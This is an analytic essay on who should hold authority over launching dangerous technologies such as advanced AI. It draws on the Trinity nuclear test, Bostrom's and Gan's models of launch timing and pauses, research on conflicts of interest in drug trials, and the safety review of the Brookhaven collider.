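# Who should decide when to launch a dangerous and valuable technology

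## What a launch decision is and who takes part in it

Some technologies are valuable to many people and dangerous to others who had no part in making them. Nuclear weapons, new medicines, passenger aircraft and advanced artificial intelligence are examples. Someone in the organisation that built the technology usually decides when it is ready for use outside the laboratory. The first test of a nuclear weapon is a well-documented example of this decision.

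### The Trinity test

The test, code-named Trinity, took place at about 5:30 a.m. on 16 July 1945 on an Army bombing range in New Mexico. General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos. The scientists there trusted their uranium bomb enough to use it without a full-scale trial, but not the plutonium bomb, which used explosives to squeeze a sphere of metal until it sustained a chain reaction. The test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, said one reason for the trial was that the enemy might recover the plutonium if the first attempt failed over enemy territory (quoted in Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*).

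Three years earlier, at a small meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller had asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb made it hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, heating the air around them and perhaps spreading the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) prints in full an interview in which Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, found it extremely unlikely, and by his own account soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

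Teller later assigned the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski, and the two wrote up a fuller calculation with Cloyd Marvin. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would add energy to hot air with how fast electrons would radiate it away. Where they lacked data, they assumed the value that made disaster likelier. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. At the worst temperature the margin was only a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), considers the refutation fairly definitive, but notes that the three left open a remote chance of some more complicated kind of burning and recommended further work.

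Everyone who checked the calculation belonged to the project. Teller, who had raised the alarm, put his name to the refutation, which counts in its favor. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the written report to 1946, a year after the test, and the science writer Philip Ball says in Nautilus that it stayed classified until 1973. Bethe maintained that the physics was clear before the bomb went off, though nobody outside the project was in a position to judge.

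### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account he had resolved to stop the project if the chance of destroying the earth came out above about three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. (Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The number has travelled loosely.)

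Whether Compton ever used such a threshold is disputed. Kent thinks he probably did, since he had every reason to correct Buck and, as far as Kent knows, never tried. Ball is more suspicious because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe attacked the figure for decades, on varying grounds. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had kept worrying because he had never seen the calculations. In 2000, in a message that reached Kent through a colleague, he suggested that Compton had made the number up on the spot. These explanations do not fit together very well, but in all of them the number did not come from a calculation. Kent's reading of the Los Alamos report supports Bethe on this point, because the report contains no probability of catastrophe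 and nothing from which to derive one.

So the threshold was probably never used to make a decision, because there was no estimate to compare with it. Compton was also not in charge by July 1945. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* describes him as a project consultant in Chicago whom Oppenheimer invited to the test. The story still matters because of Kent's other point, that if Compton meant what Buck reported, a single scientist had privately decided what chance of ending human life was acceptable. Kent found physicists still setting such limits for themselves when they reviewed the safety of particle colliders half a century later.

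### Fallout, and the order to fire

Fallout was the danger that reached outsiders. Groves recalled that nobody paid attention to it until the physicist Joseph Hirschfelder raised it about six months before the test. Rain would bring radioactive debris down in concentrated patches, and the wrong wind would carry it over towns. Jack Hubbard, the project's meteorologist, therefore recommended 18–19 July or 20–21 July and listed the 16th only as a possibility. The project chose the 16th, the earliest date its divisions could be ready. Carr attributes the hurry to the Potsdam conference, where President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin and needed to know whether the bomb worked. Groves ordered the test for the 16th. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025), he added that every day of delay might prolong the war by a day.

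A storm arrived the night before, and firing in the rain at 4 a.m. as planned would have contaminated the surrounding area. The leaders moved the shot to 5:30, accepting that more people would be awake to see it, and at 4:45 Hubbard forecast usable but not ideal conditions. Bainbridge (1976), in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*, names the four men who would decide: Oppenheimer, Hubbard, Bainbridge himself and Groves's deputy, General Thomas Farrell. "One dissenting vote was sufficient to call off the shot," he wrote. Nobody dissented, and the final approval came at 5:10. For the last 45 seconds, the chemist Donald Hornig stood at a switch, ready to break the circuit if ordered to abort.

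Hubbard had the formal power to stop the test alone, but it is unclear how free he was to use it. He was advising a general who had fixed the date, had already brought in a second forecaster because he doubted Hubbard, and was still complaining about Hubbard in 1970. Carr writes that the test would not be postponed, come what may, which is hard to reconcile with a one-vote veto. The rain stopped at 4 a.m., so nobody had to find out whether a veto would have stopped the test.

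About three weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had written that no community would receive a serious dose of radiation, even on the most extreme assumptions. The group was right that the explosion would not end the world, but it was overconfident about the danger to people living nearby. *The atomic bomb* (2026) reports that these people had no warning, and that in 2020 the National Cancer Institute attributed several hundred extra cancers, mostly of the thyroid, to the explosion.

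### The roles and the three powers

| Role | Meaning | At Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Someone committed to a technology's being built and used, for money, career or belief | Groves, Oppenheimer and most of the senior staff |
| Adviser | Someone who supplies evidence or judgement. A cautious adviser demands stronger evidence of safety than the advocate does | Bethe and Konopinski on ignition; Hubbard, the more cautious, on weather |
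| Veto holder | Someone who can stop a launch but cannot order one | Hubbard, by the one-vote rule |
| Gatekeeper | A body separate from the developer, whose approval the developer must have | None |
| Launch authority | The person or body whose yes a launch needs | Groves for the date; the four men for the final go-ahead |

One person can fill several of these roles. Oppenheimer wanted the bomb to work, had a vote on whether to fire it, and was the main source of technical judgement. Groves wrote that the night's decisions had to be based largely on Oppenheimer's appraisal.

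The empty row in the table was partly deliberate. Groves refused any test site with a Native American population because Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, had jurisdiction over Indian affairs, and Groves expected him to interfere. An official like Ickes, with his own department and no stake in the bomb, is roughly a gatekeeper. An ordinary veto holder can let a launch go ahead by not objecting, as the four men at Trinity could, but a developer who needs a gatekeeper's approval has to wait until it comes.

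Whatever their titles, the people who take part in a launch decision may have the power to advise, to stop the launch or to order it. Louis Hempelmann, the doctor responsible for radiation safety at Trinity, had mostly the power to advise. After the test, he suggested that nobody enter the contaminated crater except for scientific purposes. Scientists had been bringing their wives, and in some cases their children, to see it, and Carr judges that Hempelmann's plea accomplished little.

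The power to stop a launch is different in kind, because whoever holds it does not need to persuade anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rocket launch, where the controllers at every station answer in turn and a single "no-go" stops the launch. The paper distinguishes technical control, which means that a machine can be stopped, from institutional control, which means that an identifiable person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it. Hornig had his hand on the switch at Trinity, but he was waiting for someone else's decision. The paper argues that AI companies both build the systems and decide whether to release them, while outside evaluators can warn against a release but cannot stop it.

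The power to order a launch leaves the most room for error, because a launch authority can launch too early or delay needlessly. Someone who can only stop launches can cause needless delay but cannot launch too early.

### Launches in stages, and launches that cannot be undone

A launch is the step that exposes outsiders to a technology's effects. At Trinity, the first nuclear test, this took an instant. A drug company, by contrast, may give a medicine to a few volunteers, then to thousands, then sell it, and a software company may open a product to selected users before everyone else. Each expansion exposes new people and needs its own approval, so each is a launch, even if none looks like the moment of decision.

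In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) accepts that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might arrive through gradual advances and deployments, but he models a single launch event and expects the reasoning to carry over. That seems fair for comparing launch dates but less safe for working out who decides, because a gradual release can spread the authority over many people, none of whom thinks of the decision as theirs. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions, and that a record of only the last one will miss the choices that made it inevitable.

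Launching a technology in stages is useful when people learn from each stage. In May 1945 the Trinity team blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with dissolved radioactive material, to see where the material would go. Some 98% of the material rose into the sky, far more than they had predicted. Hempelmann concluded that it was very unlikely to reach the ground, and Carr thinks Oppenheimer was similarly reassured. The bomb in July was more than two hundred times as powerful. If the danger changes with scale, a small first stage is weak evidence about a large second one.

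A launch is reversible if someone can later end the exposure and undo most of the harm, though reversibility is a matter of degree. A company can recall a medicine from pharmacies, but not the doses that patients have already swallowed. A veto can prevent an irreversible launch only if someone uses it beforehand, and at Trinity the last opportunity was Hornig's switch. Waiting can also cause permanent losses, even though it leaves open the option of launching later. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes against going without superintelligence, and anyone who believes that the technology would prevent many of them has to count the delay as a real harm.

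### "When" and "whether"

A launch authority can be wrong in two ways. A wrong launch is launching when waiting would have been better, and a wrong delay is waiting when launching would have been better. Both terms refer to which option was actually better, not to whether the authority decided sensibly. Because luck can make a careful authority's launch turn out badly or a reckless one's turn out well, Rosenbacke and colleagues want any later review to examine whether the evidence was disclosed and the warnings answered, instead of judging the outcome.

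Launching today should be compared with waiting, but people often compare it with abandoning the technology instead. Suppose a success is worth 100 units, a failure nothing, and never launching 10. With a 20% risk of failure, launching today is worth 80 on average. If a year's delay would cut the risk to 5% and reduce the value of a success to 95, launching next year is worth about 90. The fact that 80 is more than 10 shows that the technology should be launched, but not that it should be launched today. Bostrom compares the decision to that of a heart patient who needs a dangerous operation and may gain by waiting for a more skilful surgeon, but may also die while waiting.

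By July 1945 the leaders at Los Alamos had long since decided to test the bomb, but they still had to choose between the 16th and a day with better weather shortly afterwards. The general case for having the bomb does not help in judging that choice. Anyone who calls the 16th a wrong launch would have to compare the likely fallout on the two days and weigh the difference against the disadvantage of Truman negotiating without the test result.

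### Judging whoever decides

The people who build a dangerous and valuable technology usually believe in it and stand to gain from it. Should they also have the power to order its launch? If not, who should have that power, or the power to veto a launch? Candidates for either role can be judged on four grounds.

Accuracy depends on how often the candidate would launch or delay wrongly, and how serious those errors would be. A candidate is free from interest if it does not stand to gain or lose from the decision in ways that could bias its judgement. Groves, for example, had a deadline to meet, as did everyone who reported to him.

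Accountability means that the candidate has to answer for the decision afterwards and that the answer can have consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on the consequences, and call an explanation that can change nothing mere answerability. After the Trinity test, the Army told the newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. A comprehensive scientific analysis of the fallout did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until 1987, so for most of the intervening years there was little public evidence for anyone to answer to.

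Legitimacy is the right to decide on behalf of the people exposed to the danger, based on their consent or on a process they have reason to accept. Even the chain of command behind the Trinity test is unclear. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, found the memoirs of Groves and his subordinate Kenneth Nichols inconclusive about whether the president approved the test, and raised the possibility that it went ahead without any action by him.

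A possible decision-maker may be well qualified in one respect and poorly qualified in another. Before the Trinity test, the people who knew most about the atomic bomb also wanted it to go off. The ranchers and townspeople downwind had the strongest claim to be asked, but few of them could have checked the calculation that the bomb would not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

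## What makes one launch date better than another

Nobody can judge how accurate a launch authority is without some idea of what the right date would have been. While a finished technology sits unused, its developers may find and fix faults, which lowers the chance of disaster at launch, but people go on suffering whatever harm the technology would have prevented. Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as the added safety outweighs the added harm, and the best date is when the two balance. Regulators face the same choice when they decide how much evidence to demand for a new medicine.

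Bostrom's working paper on superintelligence quantifies this balance. It counts only the interests of people already alive. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, whereas an impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later.

### Now or never

The paper first compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when x is below about 97%.

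The general version allows for differences in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. At a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by the rate, so the future is worth q₀/m₀ without a launch and q₁/m₁ after a success. Launching is better when (1 − x)q₁/m₁ exceeds q₀/m₀, or

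x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. The length of life matters much more. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold drops to 33%.

The 97% threshold bears only on whether to launch at all, not on when.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the launch happen at any time. He assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at some level and falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, and that people keep dying at the ordinary rate until the launch. The best date is the one that gives people alive today the most expected years of life. The table shows some of his results.

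| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

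(The 31 years comes from Bostrom's formula. His published table repeats 14.3 years in that cell, apparently a misprint.)

The optimal wait is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If the research achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait for it, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. In the model, never launching is best only when the initial risk is 99% and research achieves nothing.

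These results also depend on what people want. In the table, launching immediately is best when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the distant centuries count for little and the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching immediately is best again. If people are also reluctant to gamble the years they have for a chance of many more, the best wait is 4.4 years. When risk falls by 10% a year, the same changes matter less, and the best wait stays between about 7 and 11 years. With all three changes and an initial risk of 50%, the risk at the best launch date is still about 21%.

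### A worked example

A simpler model, which Binder published in 2021, makes the effect of a wrong estimate easier to see. Bostrom cites it as an earlier treatment of the problem. Binder's decider wants only to reach a successful launch, and each year of waiting brings some chance of losing everything to another cause. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional growth in the chance of success equals that yearly risk. For example, if the chance of success is 80% and rising by 2 percentage points a year, it is growing by 2.5% a year, so it is time to launch if the risk from waiting is also 2.5% a year.

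Suppose the launch risk at time t is p(t) = p₀e^(−kt), where p₀ is the risk today and k is the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m be the yearly hazard of waiting. The decider maximises (1 − p(t))e^(−mt), which is the chance that the launch succeeds multiplied by the chance of surviving until then. Waiting a little longer improves the chance of success at a rate of kp and costs m(1 − p). The two are equal when

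p = m/(m + k)

Let m be 0.025, which is Bostrom's death rate of one person in 40 each year, and let k be 0.1. The decider should then launch when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.125, or 20%. If the true risk today is 50%, reaching 20% takes ln(0.5/0.2)/0.1, or about 9.2 years. An average person has a 79.5% chance of living that long, and the launch then has an 80% chance of succeeding, so the value of this plan is 0.636.

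The next table compares deciders who are right about everything except today's risk, which is really 50%.

| Believed risk today | Wait | True risk at launch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 50% | 0.500 |
| 50% | 9.2 years | 20% | 0.636 |
| 80% | 13.9 years | 12.5% | 0.619 |
| 100% | 16.1 years | 10% | 0.602 |

The decider who puts the risk at 20% and the one who puts it at 80% are both wrong by 30 points, but the optimist loses 0.136, almost eight times the pessimist's loss of 0.017. Even someone who is certain that a launch today would be fatal does much better than the optimist, provided they believe safety work is making progress.

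This is partly because the same error in belief moves the date by different amounts. The optimist launches 9.2 years too early, while the pessimist launches 4.7 years too late. But even a launch 9.2 years too late would be worth 0.582, a loss of 0.054, which is well under half the optimist's loss. Safety work removes nearly five points of risk in the first year and less each year after that, so skipping the early years adds the most risk. However, waiting more than about 26 years is worse than launching at once, and never launching is worth nothing in this model, which counts only lives that reach a successful launch.

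The best date also changes with the decider's values. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would ignore ordinary deaths and set m at the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1%, the best moment comes when the launch risk has fallen to 1%, after about 39 years. For people alive today, that plan is worth only 0.37, less than an immediate launch, because most of them would be dead by then. By the survival standard, the 9.2-year plan gives humanity a 79% chance, against 95% for the 39-year plan. So two deciders who agree on every fact can be 30 years apart, and no safety test would settle their disagreement. (Old and young people differ over the date for a similar reason.)

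Binder's condition also implies that people who feel threatened should accept more risk from a launch. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at a risk of about 9%, nine times the level that suits humanity as a whole.

### When delay is the worse mistake

Which of the two errors is worse depends on how high the risk is today and how fast safety work reduces it. If safety work reduces risk by only about 1% a year, the threshold rises to 71%, so launching at once is best when the true risk is 50%. The optimist then loses nothing, while the pessimist who believes the risk is 80% waits 11 years and ends up with 0.417 instead of 0.500. Pessimism is also the worse error if safety work is effective but today's risk is already below the threshold. Anyone who says that it is always better to err on the side of caution is assuming that the risk is high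 now and that waiting will reduce it.

Underestimating safety research can even lead a decider to launch too early. In the original example, a decider who knows that today's risk is 50%, but thinks safety work removes only 2% of it a year, would launch immediately and lose as much as the optimist.

The example also assumes that failure is final and worth nothing. If a failure would be as bad as a success is good, perhaps because people would survive in terrible conditions, the acceptable risk halves to 10% and the best wait grows to 16 years. If people could repair the damage and learn from it, the loss from an early launch would be smaller than the table shows.

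Finally, Bostrom's models assume that the decider has no rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the chance of ruin is the same whoever launches first, the option to delay has no value as a hedge. That follows only if a rival would launch anyway, and just as dangerously as the party holding back would have. Bostrom also warns that attempts to delay can backfire, because work may move to less scrupulous developers, or computing power may pile up during a pause and make later progress faster and riskier. For such reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

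### Early pauses and late ones

The worked example assumes a value for k, but nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) centres on this unknown in an economic model that builds on Binder and Bostrom. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Danger comes both from running its current model and from advancing to a stronger one, and a pause stops only the danger from advancing.

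A month's pause is therefore worth the knowledge gained in that month, multiplied by all the danger still ahead, minus the danger of running the existing model for another month. Gan bases the size of these dangers on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's example, there is a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI during an 18-month rush to systems better than top human experts. At the start of that period, a month's pause lowers the risk by about three percentage points. After about month 16, a pause raises the risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. One proposal that Gan examines reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and for safety. If safety research produces nothing, this proposal raises the risk by about five percentage points because it prolongs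 exposure to dangerous models.

Bostrom prefers a late pause, after a system is built but before it is released, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before the system exists, researchers can only practise on its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use its abilities in their work, so he expects a burst of safety progress followed by diminishing returns. In his model, risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% after that. For many starting levels of risk, the best pause lasts somewhere between a few months and a few years. Rushing to build the system can even be worthwhile if it brings the productive period forward.

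The exact lengths of the pauses in Bostrom's table deserve little weight. They are very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed that progress would slow down. The model shows that a decider should stop waiting when further research no longer brings enough benefit to justify the delay, but Bostrom chose the date on which that happens.

Gan estimates that a year-long pause, with the freed computing power going to safety, is best started immediately, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. Starting about nine months in is best only if research becomes that much more productive and half of the early knowledge also loses its value as models grow stronger. Even then, the late pause cuts the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate one. In this scenario, whether the company pauses matters far more than when, though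 Gan says the figures rest on judgement rather than measurement.

### Letting the evidence set the date

Safety work also produces information, which a sensible decider would use to revise the launch date rather than keep to one fixed in advance. In his last model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that the system fails equals its risk at that moment. A system with an 80% risk therefore fails four times out of five, while one with a 5% risk nearly always passes. The tests are much better at exposing a very dangerous system than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one, since systems with those risks pass 90% and 80% of the time.

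With testing, the best plan is to launch if the results so far are good enough and otherwise keep working. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, this policy postpones the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where later safety work is more productive, it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Testing improves the expected result in all eight scenarios by at most 3.6%, though he attributes the small gains partly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumed.

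The benefit of testing also depends on who decides. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if the decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. A launch authority with a fixed deadline can therefore gain almost nothing from even excellent tests. At Trinity, bad weather delayed the explosion by an hour and a half, but Groves had already fixed the day.

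### Whose lives the models count

Critics of the paper have mostly objected to what it leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among his greatest influences on AI, finds it striking that a philosopher known for defending the interests of future people now leaves them out of the calculation. He calls the paper's statement that it takes only the person-affecting view a kind of "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while policymakers absorb them. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of imminent extinction. If so, a calculation that adds up years does not represent their preferences. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

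In the discussion after the paper appeared online, Bostrom replied that he regards the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible view, worth examining separately, but not as the whole truth. He also pointed out that the paper does consider people's concern for one another. Parents who want a safer future for their children would favour delay, while children who want their ageing parents to survive would favour haste. That is a fair answer about families, but it leaves out anyone who cares whether humanity continues after everyone now living is dead.

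Bostrom writes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. One reader objects that, if so, a 97% chance that everybody dies is equivalent to a deal that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Most people would find that deal monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble even worse, because the deal leaves survivors who could rebuild.

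Bostrom answered that 97% is only the risk above which a launch stops raising life expectancy, not a level he meant as acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing a technology to go ahead, even if the numbers are the same. The first answer is correct about the simple model, but the reader pointed out that launching can also be best at high risk under the later ones. In the basic timing model, for instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 32%. The second answer may well be right, but it relies on a moral distinction that none of the models includes.

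Even a modest concern for future people changes the date considerably. Another suggestion from the discussion was to suppose that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the worked example, the best plan is worth 0.636 to people alive today, so they would accept a plan worth about 0.573. The wait then grows from 9 years to about 19, and the risk at launch falls from 20% to about 7%.

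## Conflict of interest: what it is and what it does

In the last section's main example, underestimating the danger of a launch was a much worse mistake than overestimating it. People who would gain from an early launch have a reason to make that mistake. Medicine has well-developed rules for dealing with such people, because doctors and researchers often take money from the companies whose products they judge.

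### The definition

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the standard definition of a conflict of interest in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993). Its central idea, quoted in Spevick's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (2003), is that professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as money. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine refined this definition in a 2009 report. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies) defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone.

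For a launch authority, the primary interest is choosing the date that is best for the people the launch will affect. Secondary interests are whatever else the authority would gain or lose by the choice.

Bias is an actual distortion of judgement, which can occur without a conflict of interest and doesn't always result from one. Corruption means putting the secondary interest first, usually knowingly, as when an inspector sells an approval. The National Academies would leave that to the rules on misconduct and kickbacks. Honest disagreement requires no secondary interest. The two deciders in the last section agreed on every fact, and their best launch dates were 30 years apart only because they differed on whose lives to count. A launch authority also doesn't have a conflict of interest merely because some people would die if it delayed and others might die if it launched too soon. Both groups'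 lives are part of the primary interest, so this is a hard choice between obligations.

People accused of a conflict of interest often reply that money would never sway them, or ask to be judged by their decisions rather than their finances. The National Academies answer that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, that most of the people affected by a decision cannot evaluate it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage has happened.

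Conflicts can be mild or severe. The likelihood of undue influence depends on the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. The possible harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone can hold the person to account. The conflict is severe by almost all of these measures if a founder with a large shareholding decides alone when to release a technology that could harm millions.

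### What an advocate stands to gain

Shares in the developer are the most obvious interest. The results of one trial may sharply raise the value of a stake in a small biotechnology company or make it worthless. Conflict rules focus on money because it is easy to measure and regulate. The National Academies do not claim that money corrupts people more than other rewards do.

Credit for being first can matter as much, particularly when a rival could make the discovery during a pause. Careers and past effort also matter. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that closing a large physics experiment would waste billions of dollars already spent and upend many careers. Some advocates may also hope that the technology will save their own lives. Bostrom notes that the old and the gravely ill have the least time to wait for it.

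These interests remain even when the advocate would share in a disaster. Johnson describes how the astronaut Mike Mullane stayed on the upper deck of the space shuttle *Atlantis* during re-entry to enjoy the view. His assigned seat was below, next to the escape hatch, which he was supposed to open for the crew in an emergency. Mullane thought the view was worth a slightly higher chance of dying, but he also raised that chance for his crewmates, who got nothing in return. Economists call this moral hazard. An advocate who expects a fortune or a Nobel Prize from a launch can likewise rationally accept a danger that isn't worthwhile for everyone else.

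### Three hard cases

An unpaid enthusiast who holds no shares but believes that a technology will do enormous good has no conflict of interest under the definition. Her belief is an opinion about the primary interest, and if opinions counted as conflicts, everyone who had thought about the launch would have one, including the cautious advisers. She may still be biased, since people tend to find reasons for what they hope is true. After ten years of speeches promoting the technology, her reputation may also depend on it, which would give her a secondary interest that a financial disclosure form would not reveal.

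Suppose a founder has a disease that gives him two years to live on average, and a successful launch would cure him. In the last section's main example, people with an ordinary death rate do best to launch when the risk has fallen to 20%. For the founder, the same formula puts the acceptable risk at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. If today's risk is 50%, launching now gives him a 50% chance of being cured. Waiting the 9.2 years that would be best for people with an ordinary death rate cuts his chance to less than 1%. He can get every fact right and still choose a date that is wrong for most people, so he could fairly represent the dying but should not be the one who decides when to launch. His survival is part of the primary interest, because he is one of the people affected, and it becomes a secondary interest only when he counts it as more than one life among billions.

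The third person is a safety chief whose budget and standing grow as colleagues become more afraid. This conflict of interest favours delay. If a false warning leads the company to cancel the launch, nobody may ever learn that it was false, so the safety chief is unlikely to be blamed. The conflict is usually less dangerous than the founder's, because a safety chief seldom has the power to order a launch.

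None of this is a reason to ignore the safety chief. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, points out that colleagues who resent the safety team's resources, or whose plans the team upsets, have their own interests in attacking its motives. Price thinks well-designed procedures should filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The safety chief's interest does affect that credibility to some extent, so it makes sense to check the evidence behind the warning as carefully as the advocate's evidence.

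### What sponsorship does to results

Drug trials provide the best evidence of what a conflict of interest does. Many trials address similar questions and most reports name the funder, so researchers can compare results by source of funding. In a 2017 review published by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 such comparisons. These covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

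The evidence on harms is weaker. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, in which sponsored studies were also less likely to find harms. In the larger review, the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference.

Sponsored studies did no worse on standard quality checks, and they did better at concealing which treatment each patient received. The difference in results may arise when a company chooses a weak drug for comparison or decides which outcomes to publish. Some of it may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

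The degree of industry involvement also seems to matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* analysed 409 trials with full or partial industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Having a publicly available protocol made no clear difference, with results favouring the sponsor in 90% of trials that had one and 84% of those that did not.

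These trials generally followed a written plan, and many of the sponsors had to satisfy a regulator. A developer privately judging whether a product is safe enough to release usually has more discretion, so a conflict of interest could distort that judgement more.

### What disclosure does to advice

A common remedy is to make advisers declare their interests. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Some participants guessed what a jar was worth after a short look from a distance, and earned more for more accurate guesses. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did.

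Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. They guessed less accurately and earned less money than guessers who did not know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or may have felt entitled to exaggerate more because the guessers had been warned.

The three researchers found the effect again in 2011, with advice about house prices. But Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict did so more often if they would have to disclose it, and Sah found in 2019 that disclosure reduced bias where the professional norm was to put clients first. Disclosure therefore seems to work best by persuading people to avoid a conflict or reminding them of their duty. A founder with most of his wealth in the company cannot easily avoid the conflict, and the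 public cannot know how much to discount his assurances.

### The collider at Brookhaven

Physicists with a stake in an experiment have twice assessed whether it could destroy the Earth. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999, as it neared completion, a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves until they consumed the planet. He considered this implausible and added that producing strangelets would be "an extraordinary discovery".

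After a surge of press inquiries, Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Wilczek, Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and Jack Sandweiss, for a report. Busza led one of the experiments waiting to use the machine. Before the panel finished, Jaffe called the safety question "absurd" in an interview that Johnson quotes, and said the director feared that ignoring it would hurt the laboratory's reputation. Three physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, wrote a separate review. CERN was planning a similar experiment, so it might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, but a real danger would have threatened its own plans too.

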